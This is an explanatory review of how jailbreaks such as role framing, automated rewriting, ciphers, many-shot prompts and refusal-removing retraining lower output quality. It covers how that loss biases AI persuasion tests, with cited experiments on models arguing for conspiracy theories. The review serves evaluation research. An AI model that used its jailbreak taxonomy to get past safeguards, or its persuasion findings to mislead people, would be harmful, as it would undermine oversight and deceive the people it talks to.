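# Do jailbreaks make AI models less persuasive? Output degradation as a source of error in persuasion tests

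## Why do persuasion tests use jailbreaks, and what can go wrong?

Persuasion tests measure how much a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe or do. Academic researchers and the companies that build the models run these tests because a persuasive model could help a propagandist or a fraudster as easily as a health campaign. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess their most capable models for several risks, including harmful manipulation.

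Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, and models often refuse to argue for the claims that matter most in a risk assessment, such as the claim that a vaccine is a plot. A researcher who wants to know how persuasive a model could be if misused may therefore jailbreak it first. A jailbreak is any input or retraining that gets a safety-trained model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse or pull them off the task, and when that happens the test underestimates how persuasive the model can be.

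### How a persuasion score is formed

In a typical test with human participants, a person rates a claim from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), has a typed conversation with the model, and rates the claim again. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used conversations of this kind to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the model tried to rebut that evidence.

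*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) extended the design so that the model could argue either way. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants whose first belief rating fell between 25 and 75, which left room for belief to move in both directions. They then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. The conversation ran until the participant had sent ten messages or chose to stop.

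The persuasion score is the average change in belief towards the side the researchers assigned to the model. For one participant it is

score = d × (rating after − rating before),

where d is +1 if the model's job was to argue for the claim and −1 if its job was to argue against it. One participant started at 49 on the theory that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour, talked to a model arguing for it, and finished at 99. That conversation scores +50. Had the model's job been to argue against the theory, the same movement would score −50. Negative scores are possible, in other words, and they turn out to matter a good deal.

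Some teams also subtract the change that would have happened without the model. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They compared people who talked to the model with a control group who read one-sided information cards. Costello and colleagues had no such group, because earlier work with their design had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. A ten-point effect therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two designs.

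A cheaper kind of test replaces the human listener with a second language model. Researchers can then test topics that would be unethical to try on people, though a simulated listener may not react as a person would.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Every persuasion score has two ingredients: how far the model moves belief when it tries, and how often it tries. The usual words for them are capability and willingness. (Willingness is only shorthand for observed behaviour and implies nothing about what a model wants.)

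Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built a test that measures only a model's willingness to persuade. They counted persuasion attempts, which are messages apparently meant to change someone's beliefs or intended actions, whether or not they succeed. The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which the model makes such an attempt in the assigned direction. In their human studies, Akbulut and colleagues similarly measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it influenced participants. More frequent use of the tactics did not reliably predict more influence.

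In Study 4 of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, for example, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 American adults to one of four leading models of the time, all with default safety settings and no jailbreak. In the half of the experiment relevant here, the researchers instructed the model to make the most compelling case that the conspiracy theory was true and expressly allowed it to invent evidence. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs, then assessed from the first substantive reply whether the model was trying to argue for the assigned side.

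| Model told to argue for the theory | Attempt rate | Average change in belief, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | +23.2 | 19.9 to 26.4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | +20.9 | 17.2 to 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | +16.1 | 11.1 to 21.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21.4% | −14.0 | −17.4 to −10.6 |

GPT-5.2 rarely tried to promote the conspiracy theories. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and openly declined the task (a refusal) in another 15.6%. Its belief score of −14.0 therefore mostly reflects debunking, and doesn't show that the model is bad at promoting conspiracy theories.

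A rough calculation shows how little the −14.0 figure constrains estimates of the model's ability. If the rare attempts had no effect, all the other conversations must have lowered belief by about 18 points on average. If the attempts raised belief by 20 points, about as much as the other three models managed, the remaining conversations must have lowered it by about 23. Both cases are plausible, given that the other three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when assigned to argue against the theory. If the open refusals had no effect, the counter-arguments must have lowered belief by about 22 points in the first case and 29 in the second, and 29 seems a little high. That is still very weak evidence about the model's ability.

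Excluding the conversations in which GPT-5.2 didn't try to persuade doesn't fully solve the problem either. The model may have argued only for the milder or more defensible theories, which would make the remaining conversations an unrepresentative sample.

The same mixing probably affects the three compliant models on a smaller scale, since their scores rank in the same order as their attempt rates. In Study 3, where Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. If failed conversations in Study 4 lowered belief by a similar amount, they would account for roughly 3 points of the 7-point gap between Gemini and Claude.

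Newer models show the pattern too. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model has to write a paragraph supporting a false factual claim, and a second model reads the paragraph and answers a question about the claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did support the claim, the reader gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The more often a model declined, openly or by correcting the claim, the lower it scored (a rank correlation of −0.81). The 91% isn't a clean measure of skill, because the reader was a fairly weak language model and the paragraphs that supported the claim may again be unrepresentative. Still, it is evidence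 against the idea that a low overall score means a weak persuader.

Researchers have no common rule for scoring refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted tests from seven academic studies and found that five had not mentioned refusals, one had counted them as failed outputs, and one had reported them as a separate safety result. Scoring a refusal as zero is reasonable when measuring how the model behaves as released, but wrong when measuring what it could do once someone has bypassed its safety training.

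### Jailbreaks as the remedy

If refusals spoil the measurement, the obvious move is to get rid of them. Jailbreaks fall into a few broad families:

- Added framing surrounds the request with extra text, such as a role or a fictional setting, that makes the model more likely to comply.
- Automated rewriting uses a second program, often another language model, to reword the request until the target model answers.
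- Encoding or translation puts the request into a cipher or a different language, where the safety training may work less well.
- Many-example prompts place a long series of sample exchanges before the request, all of them showing an assistant that complies.
- Retraining changes the model itself, and produces a jailbreak-tuned model: one whose refusals have gone because of further training, so that it needs no special prompt.

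Developers can also test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not taught to refuse. Outside researchers usually have to work with the released model.

Jailbreaks can be extremely effective at getting models to attempt persuasion. Kowal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on five kinds of plainly harmful topic, and it refused between 9% and 39% of the time, depending on the kind. After jailbreak-tuning, it refused at most 2% of the time on each kind and attempted persuasion at least 93% of the time. Costello and colleagues also used a jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o to reduce refusals in their Study 1, then repeated the experiment with the standard model.

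A high attempt rate, however, shows only that the model is trying. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separately measured how often a jailbreak gets an answer and how often those answers are correct. It defines the jailbreak tax as the share of its normal performance that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its accuracy on mathematics questions, although some jailbreaks caused almost no loss.

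If a model normally moves belief by 20 points but manages only 15 under a jailbreak, its jailbreak tax would be 25%. Researchers can calculate this only if they know the normal effect. They can measure how well the unmodified model answers a maths question, but if it refuses to defend a claim, they have no normal score to compare with, which makes the error easy to overlook in a persuasion test.

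### Four explanations for one low score

An evaluator might jailbreak a model, have it argue for a false claim with several hundred people, and find an average shift of 3 points. The model may be a weak persuader, in which case the result is accurate.

The model may also still refuse in some conversations. If a jailbreak works in one conversation out of five, and refusals don't change people's beliefs, a true effect of 15 points will shrink to an average of 3.

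Another type of failure is the off-task output, a response that isn't a refusal but doesn't do what the evaluator asked. GPT-5.2's debunking in Study 4 is an example, because the model argued fluently and at length for the wrong side. Other cases are harder to spot. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, Qwen3-32b had to argue for deceiving minors online and instead described how investigators expose people who do that. The reply is on topic and sounds cooperative but contains no argument for the assigned claim, so a check that looks only for refusal phrases would miss it.

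Finally, the jailbreak may degrade the model's output. The model argues for the assigned side, but it gives vaguer evidence than it normally would or fails to respond to what the participant just wrote. This is the most difficult of the possible errors for an evaluator because a poor attempt still counts as an attempt, so attempt rates can reveal leftover refusals and off-task outputs but not lost quality.

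Several of these problems can occur in the same test, and they need different fixes. An evaluator who sees leftover refusals might try a stronger jailbreak, which could well make things worse if the main problem was damaged output.

### Why an underestimate matters

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance on a test. According to a summary of the Code of Practice in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that minimize underestimates and match what potential misusers could do. A jailbreak used for elicitation works against this requirement if it weakens the model's arguments.

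Underestimating a model's persuasiveness can change a decision when its score is near a threshold. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that can move belief by at least 12 points on a dangerous topic. A model with a true score of 15 and a jailbreak tax of 30% would score 10.5 on the test and be released without those safeguards. An overestimate can also do harm, by leading to unneeded restrictions or perhaps a delayed release, but these are much easier to reverse than a mistaken release, particularly when the model's weights are public and anyone can retrain it.

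A score lowered by the evaluator's jailbreak can understate the risk from malicious users, even though they have to jailbreak the model too. The lower score would be realistic if nobody ever used a better jailbreak than the evaluator's. But jailbreaks vary enormously in how much they degrade a model's output, and an attacker can look for one that degrades it less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found on biology and science questions that the loss shrinks as models get stronger, and recommended that developers not rely on it in their safety cases.

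If persuasion follows the same pattern, comparisons between generations of models would overstate the growth in persuasive ability, because the jailbreak would lower an older model's score more than its successor's.

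## How much accuracy do jailbroken models lose on questions with known answers?

The best measurements of how much a jailbreak degrades a model's output come from questions with known answers. Researchers can give a model the same thousand maths problems with and without a jailbreak and count the right answers, which they can't do with arguments for a conspiracy theory. Nearly all the evidence on the size of this effect therefore concerns maths, science and general knowledge.

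### The first experiments

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, started from a published result they couldn't reproduce. Earlier researchers had reported that translating forbidden questions into a less common language got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time, and had printed the opening of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues generated complete replies, GPT-4 didn't refuse, but it gave no usable information. It just said to plan the project, gather materials and test the result.

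They suspected that jailbreaks make models worse at a task as well as less likely to refuse it. When a safety-trained model answers a harmful question poorly, the cause could be reduced ability or partial refusal. So they ran two experiments in which the model would have answered even without a jailbreak.

Souly and colleagues ran two experiments on how jailbreaks affect the quality of a model's answers. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 forbidden questions and gave them to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B retrained so that it no longer refuses. A judge model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Because a jailbreak can't make Dolphin more willing to answer, any change in its answers must come from the jailbreak's effect on quality. In the second experiment, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice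 exam covering 57 subjects, and tested GPT-4o on them.

The jailbreaks that were best at stopping three safety-trained models from refusing tended to lower Dolphin's grades and GPT-4o's exam scores.

Souly and colleagues present this as a trend across jailbreaks, without giving an average loss. Their exam has 171 questions, which is too few for a very exact figure. A score near 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a single jailbreak would have to lower the score considerably before anyone could be sure of the effect.

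The trend may also be partly an artefact. Souly and colleagues measured how often a jailbreak worked by searching the replies for refusal phrases, and an incoherent reply easily passes that check. A jailbreak could therefore look successful because it ruins the model's output.

Later work confirms that the lack of a refusal is a poor sign that an answer is useful. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, checked jailbroken answers against outside sources and reclassified many apparent successes as invalid. But this kind of check shows only that an answer is wrong. To find out whether the model would have got it wrong anyway, a researcher also needs the model's score without the jailbreak.

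### Making harmless questions forbidden

Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then used jailbreaks to get them to answer again. This let the researchers compare each model's accuracy after the jailbreak with its accuracy before it learned to refuse.

The test questions were 1,000 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K collection, 1,000 four-option biosecurity questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and competition maths problems at several levels of difficulty. Most of the models were versions of Meta's open LLaMA 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

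The simplest way to make the models refuse was to ban the topic in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The 70-billion-parameter version then refused 99.6% of the maths problems, while the other two sizes refused 70% to 78%. A second method, retraining the models on examples of refusals, produced refusal rates of about 95% in the two smaller versions.

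Both of these refusals are artificial, and a jailbreak might affect real safety training differently. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also created EvilMath by having GPT-4o reword the maths problems to mention bombs, drugs or other alarming things while keeping the same numbers and logic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, refused 92.8% of these problems with no special instruction or retraining.

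But rewording can damage a problem or make it confusing. To control for this, Nikolić and colleagues created UnicornMath by rewording the problems again with unicorns, potions and rare gemstones. These problems are as odd as the EvilMath ones but give the model no reason to refuse. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the model had solved the UnicornMath version, and they used the UnicornMath answers as the baseline for the model's normal performance.

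LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath control problems. The two sets may not match problem for problem, but without the control, a researcher who compared jailbroken EvilMath answers with the original GSM8K score would have wrongly attributed a large drop in accuracy to the jailbreak.

I would expect the filter to introduce a small error of its own.

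A model that solved a problem partly by luck will sometimes fail it on a second attempt even without a jailbreak, so a little of the accuracy loss on EvilMath could be ordinary inconsistency.

Teaching LLaMA 3.1 8B to refuse maths questions does not seem to have made it worse in general. It scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions after the retraining, compared with 83.6% before. If the retraining had reduced its general ability, no jailbreak could have fully restored it.

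### Calculating the loss

The calculation needs two accuracies:

BaseUtil = correct answers ÷ all questions, before the model learns to refuse

JailUtil = correct answers ÷ questions answered, under the jailbreak

The jailbreak tax is then

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

LLaMA 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the grade-school problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 600 problems out of 1,000, and 300 of those answers are right. JailUtil is 300/600, or 50%, and the jailbreak tax is (93.9 − 50)/93.9, or about 47%. Someone who counted the 400 refusals as wrong answers would calculate 30% accuracy and a 68% loss. The extra 21 points would come from the jailbreak's failure to get answers, not from the quality of the answers it got.

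Leaving out refusals can skew the comparison, because BaseUtil covers every question while JailUtil covers only those the model answered. If a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions, the measured tax will be too low. This could matter for many-example prompts, which got LLaMA 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions when the system prompt banned them. The very small accuracy loss measured for these prompts on that test is based on fewer than 200 questions, which may not be typical.

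Multiple-choice tests also hide some of the damage, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. LLaMA 3.1 70B normally scores 79.2% on the biosecurity questions. A jailbreak that reduced it to guessing would lower its score to about 25%, a relative loss of 68%. On the maths problems, where the model has to produce a number, the same damage would show up as a loss of nearly 100%.

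### Large losses for some jailbreaks and almost none for others

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks. When the system prompt banned maths questions, LLaMA 3.1 70B lost 91% of its accuracy on grade-school maths under one automated rewriting method, and answered only about 8 in every 100 questions correctly. The largest loss on any of their maths tests was 92%.

Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. An instruction cancelling the ban restored the model's full accuracy on both maths and biosecurity, and retraining and many-example prompts preserved most of it. Getting past a refusal therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

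Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% in accuracy on EvilMath. Two automated rewriting methods got it to answer more than 99% of the time, so a researcher who looked only at the refusal rate would have thought the methods worked almost perfectly.

The wrong answers can look convincing to a reader without the answer key. In one problem, a worker who is paid in cargo gets several raises, and the question asks how far his earnings exceed another worker's starting pay after 20 shipments. The model solved the harmless version correctly and got 20 kilograms. When a jailbreak made it answer the version about contraband, it explained its working in detail but split the shipments between pay rates for no good reason and got 7.

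A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. On the biosecurity questions, for example, retraining and automated rewriting had similar success rates but very different accuracy losses. This conflicts with the trend that Souly and colleagues saw. Differences in how success was counted may partly explain this, since Souly and colleagues checked for refusal phrases, while Nikolić and colleagues required an answer in a set format.

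The two teams also seem to disagree about automated rewriting, but both could be right. Souly and colleagues found it was one of the few approaches that produced actually useful answers to forbidden questions, while in the maths tests it lowered accuracy the most. A model can still give a specific and convincing answer to a question about a broad topic if rewriting has changed the question slightly. A maths problem has one correct answer, so a small change can be enough to make the model get it wrong.

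Accuracy losses weren't consistently larger on harder problems. LLaMA 3.1 70B lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the most difficult competition problems when jailbroken by automated rewriting, but it lost even more on grade-school maths. Under most jailbreaks, the 405-billion-parameter version lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

### Smaller losses in newer models

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reached a very different conclusion about stronger models. They tested five Claude models on harmless multiple-choice questions, which the models would answer without a jailbreak. Like the GPT-4o exam in the 2024 experiments, this design isolates the jailbreak's effect on the answers.

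The questions came from five tests: graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), the biology part of WMDP, virology (VCT), laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) and the planning of cloning experiments (CloningScenarios). Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards, and some came from academic papers. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used some form of encoding.

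Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question, such as requesting an immediate answer, asking for an explanation first, or telling the model to criticise its own reasoning. They kept the best of the ten scores for every combination of model, test and jailbreak, and did the same for the normal scores. Using a single wording could make the loss of accuracy from a jailbreak look larger than it has to be.

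The table gives averages over the five tests, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report for each one.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under jailbreaks | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
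| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The strongest automated attack lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% at "maximum thinking", a setting that lets the model reason at length before answering.

Even the 7.7% average probably overstates the typical loss. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost nothing on ProtocolQA, 2% on WMDP, and about 6% on both GPQA Diamond and VCT. It lost 25% on CloningScenarios, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the average. Without that test, the average would be 3.5%. CloningScenarios also seems to have only 33 questions, judging by the increments between its scores, so one question is worth 3 points.

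CloningScenarios is also an exception to the general pattern. Extra thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal score from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its jailbroken score only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the gap between them grew from 13.1 to 23.8 percentage points. The gap could also widen on any other task where a new model suddenly improves a lot.

Adjusting for lucky guesses widens the gap between models. On the WMDP questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. If guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right, Haiku 4.5 lost 47% of its accuracy above that level. The same adjustment raises the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking from 2% to 3%.

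The accuracy loss also varied widely among the 28 jailbreaks in the average. The stronger models lost almost no accuracy under many of them, while a few complicated encodings caused large losses in every model. An evaluator normally uses one jailbreak, and the loss it causes could be well above or below the average.

### Do stronger models really lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a large one. The difference between free-answer maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions doesn't explain the disagreement very well, because Nikolić and colleagues also saw no benefit from size on multiple-choice questions from WMDP.

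Differences between the models explain more of the disagreement between the two studies. On the WMDP biosecurity questions, the three LLaMA versions' accuracy without a jailbreak ranged from 69.5% to 82.8%. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Claude experiments, scored 82.2% on the biology questions from the same source. The strongest model in one study was about as accurate as the weakest model in the other on this measure. Both results could be correct if jailbreaks cause large accuracy losses in models up to roughly that level and smaller losses in stronger models.

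That explanation is a bit too simple, because WMDP accuracy is a crude measure of ability. Sonnet 4 scored only 3 points higher than Haiku 4.5, yet it lost 14% under jailbreaks while Haiku lost 33%. Sonnet must also be better at something other than biology, perhaps following complicated instructions.

The jailbreaks also differed. Two thirds of those Zhu and colleagues used were encodings, which more capable models are better at decoding. For example, Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. But decoding can't be the whole explanation, because the losses from role-play and similar framing also fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% in the stronger models.

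Zhu and colleagues didn't test automated rewriting by a second language model, the approach that did the most damage in the LLaMA experiments, so the Claude results provide no direct evidence that newer models have overcome it. Even a model strong enough to decode a cipher can't recover a detail that the rewriting program left out. Missing details may not be the only problem, since Nikolić and colleagues told some of their rewriting programs to leave the question alone and still saw large losses in accuracy.

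Zhu and colleagues' search over ten ways of asking probably also accounts for some of the difference. They estimate that using only one wording would have lowered accuracy by several points under most jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when simply asked for the answer, while the strongest models more often benefited from an instruction to decode the question first. Nikolić and colleagues didn't run such a search, so their figures are closer to what an evaluator would get from a jailbreak without further adjustment.

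The scoring rules also differ, but this difference would make the loss measured by Zhu and colleagues larger. They divided correct answers by all the questions in a test, so accuracy fell if a suspicious-looking jailbreak made a model refuse a harmless question. Nikolić and colleagues would have excluded that refusal. Some of the loss in the weaker Claude models could therefore come from refusals or failures to answer, which the table doesn't separate from wrong answers.

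The trend within the Claude family looks real. It appears on most of the tests and for nearly every jailbreak, and a company that relies on safeguards has little reason to exaggerate how well its jailbroken models perform. But all the models come from one company and probably share much of their training. Zhu and colleagues expect other families to show the same trend, which is plausible but still a prediction. The most useful next step would be to run the automated rewriting methods on the same Claude models, and the 28 jailbreaks on models from other developers.

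### Retrained models and longer tasks

Retraining appeared to reduce accuracy very little in the LLaMA experiments, but that was a favourable case, because Nikolić and colleagues retrained the models on correct answers to the same kind of question they later asked. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) found that six small open models lost an average of 13.4% on seven harmless tests after retraining removed their refusals, though they lost only 2.2% with another approach. A jailbreak-tuned model may therefore lose accuracy too.

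Jailbreaks may reduce accuracy more on longer tasks than on single questions. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on 30 open-ended biology tasks that required many steps and the use of tools. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, compared with losses of 8% to 15% on the question-and-answer tests. Training to refuse can't explain much of this drop, since the helpful-only model had no such training.

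The 40% figure is less reliable than the others because Zhu and colleagues had to adapt jailbreaks designed for single questions. They attribute at least one of the large losses to a clumsy adaptation. Jailbroken models lost little quality on AgentHarm, an earlier set of agent tasks, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that its developers tested only one jailbreak. The two results may be compatible, because one of the nine jailbreaks in the biology experiment caused a loss of only 1.7%.

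## What in a jailbreak makes outputs worse, and would it weaken persuasion?

Whether a jailbreak lowers scores on a persuasion test as much as on a maths test depends on what it damages. A model that skips a step in a calculation gets the wrong answer, but an argument that leaves out a fact may still convince people, and one that includes a made-up fact may convince them just as well.

The evidence comes from experiments on how jailbreaks affect answers to exam questions and separate experiments on which features of an AI's arguments change people's minds. Connecting the two takes some guesswork, particularly about tone.

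### Rewritten requests

Automated rewriting and translation change the request, so the model may do the wrong task well. Automated rewriting caused the largest losses in the maths experiments. Nikolić and colleagues found that translation also cut LLaMA 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%.

The request in a persuasion test is usually short, often just a claim, a side and some advice on style, so it has fewer details to lose than a maths problem. But a program that rewords a request until a model accepts it will probably make the request milder. A request to argue that a vaccine is a plot could become a request to explain why some people distrust it, and the model would then write a fair-minded explanation. Participants would still rate the original claim, so the score would fall even if the writing was good. This is an inference, because the measured losses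 come from maths and biology.

### Decoding, formats and long prompts

An encoding preserves the request, but the model has to decode the text as well as do the task, and sometimes has to encode its answer too. Zhu and colleagues found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79) when three Claude models answered graduate-level science questions. Writing in the encoding seems to do further harm. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), who found that models reason badly in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately.

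Zhu and colleagues also tested whether more complex jailbreaks do more damage. As a rough measure of complexity, they counted the tokens (words and word fragments) that each of their 28 jailbreaks added to a question. Longer jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that ranking the jailbreaks by length and by loss gave the same order. The pattern held among the encodings (0.59) and among the nine other jailbreaks (0.72). After accounting for length, they found no detectable effect from how unusual the added text was.

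Length alone can't explain why outputs get worse. The many-example prompts in the LLaMA experiments contained 50 to 200 sample exchanges but preserved most of the model's accuracy. Extra text probably does less harm when the model doesn't have to do anything with it.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of task. For each of their five tests, Zhu and colleagues measured how much a model gains, without any jailbreak, from reasoning before it answers. The gain was 25 percentage points on the graduate science questions and only 1 point on the WMDP biology questions, which mostly require recall. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% of its normal level on the science questions and by 12.0% on the biology questions. The researchers suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build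 up over several steps.

They didn't test that explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differed in subject, question length and answer format. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, didn't show the pattern. It lost 26% to 35% on every test, probably because it often failed at the decoding stage. Nikolić and colleagues also didn't find larger losses on harder maths problems.

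A persuasive conversation draws on both recall and reasoning. Supplying facts that favour one side is mostly recall, which suggests a small loss. Answering a participant's objections and staying consistent over ten messages are closer to the multi-step biology tasks, where the average loss was 40%.

That 40% partly reflects an unusual requirement that the model keep working in code. When Zhu and colleagues first tried encodings on the biology tasks, the model decoded its instructions once and then worked in ordinary language. A monitoring system would detect that, so they told the model to use the code throughout, which it did in only about a quarter to three quarters of its turns. A persuasion test wouldn't need this rule, because participants can't read a cipher and the evaluator wants replies in plain English.

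But the jailbreaks without encodings also did badly on these tasks. The largest loss, 75.6%, came from a many-example prompt. In another case, text in the jailbreak displaced the task instructions, which is an off-task failure rather than a sign of reduced ability. A jailbreak that an evaluator has tried on single questions could fail the same way in a long conversation.

### Disclaimers, hedges and changing sides

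The framing that a jailbreak adds to a prompt can show up in the reply. A model told to play a role may argue in character, tell a story instead of giving evidence, or end with a note that the content is fictional. The jailbreak may also only partly override safety training, so the model argues for the claim but keeps adding that experts disagree.

A disclaimer gives the participant an obvious reason to discount the argument. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who corrected participants after an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory. They told participants that the AI had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the study with standard GPT-4o, belief dropped by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. This supports the idea that a disclaimer would weaken persuasion, but it is almost no help in estimating by how much, because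 a full rebuttal is much stronger than a one-line disclaimer.

Some models go further and argue for the other side. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was instructed to do so. In the 60 of these conversations that they read, the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it began to present accurate facts.

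A model that occasionally changes sides can noticeably lower its average persuasion score. Suppose a model raises belief by 12 points when it argues for a theory and lowers it by 14 when it argues against. If it changes sides in one conversation out of ten, its average score falls by 2.6 points, from 12 to 9.4.

Retraining avoids most of these problems, because the prompt contains no extra text to decode and no fictional setting. But it can change how the model writes. A model retrained on short, blunt answers will probably give short, blunt answers in a persuasion test too. Whether those answers are less persuasive depends on what makes AI arguments persuasive.

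### What makes AI arguments persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

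The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its training and what it knew about the participant:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
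| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 | 8.5 |

The researchers trained a second model to pick replies by predicting which of at least twelve candidates would change the participant's opinion most. They compared the instruction to use facts with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Six other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values, did worse than using facts, and some did worse than the basic instruction.

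The number of facts seems to explain much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion. At that rate, a jailbreak would have to remove about nine claims from every conversation to reduce persuasion as much as changing sides in one conversation out of ten would.

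However, the researchers didn't vary the number of claims directly. Telling a model to use evidence probably also makes its replies longer, more specific and more confident, and any of these could contribute to the effect.

Further training by the developer made a larger difference than anything in the table. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. If ordinary updates can change a model's persuasiveness that much, retraining it to remove refusals could too, in either direction.

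Training a model on persuasive text doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues retrained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The share of accurate claims rose by nearly 5 percentage points, but persuasion barely changed (+0.26, not statistically significant). So an evaluator who finds that a jailbreak-tuned model has kept its accuracy can't assume its persuasiveness is unchanged too.

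### Cutting the length of replies

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the amount of information more directly. Its experiments had AI models compete with human persuaders, including former world debating champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

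The researchers then restricted the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it respond at human speed. It lost 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), which left it tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching. Conversations with the restricted AI had about as many turns as before, so participants hadn't given up sooner.

The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, which implies that the unrestricted AI moved it by about 14. By that estimate, the AI lost roughly 30% of its effect when it wrote about a sixth as much. A jailbreak that shortened replies by a quarter would presumably reduce persuasion much less. The experiment also slowed the AI's replies, though, so part of the loss may come from the wait.

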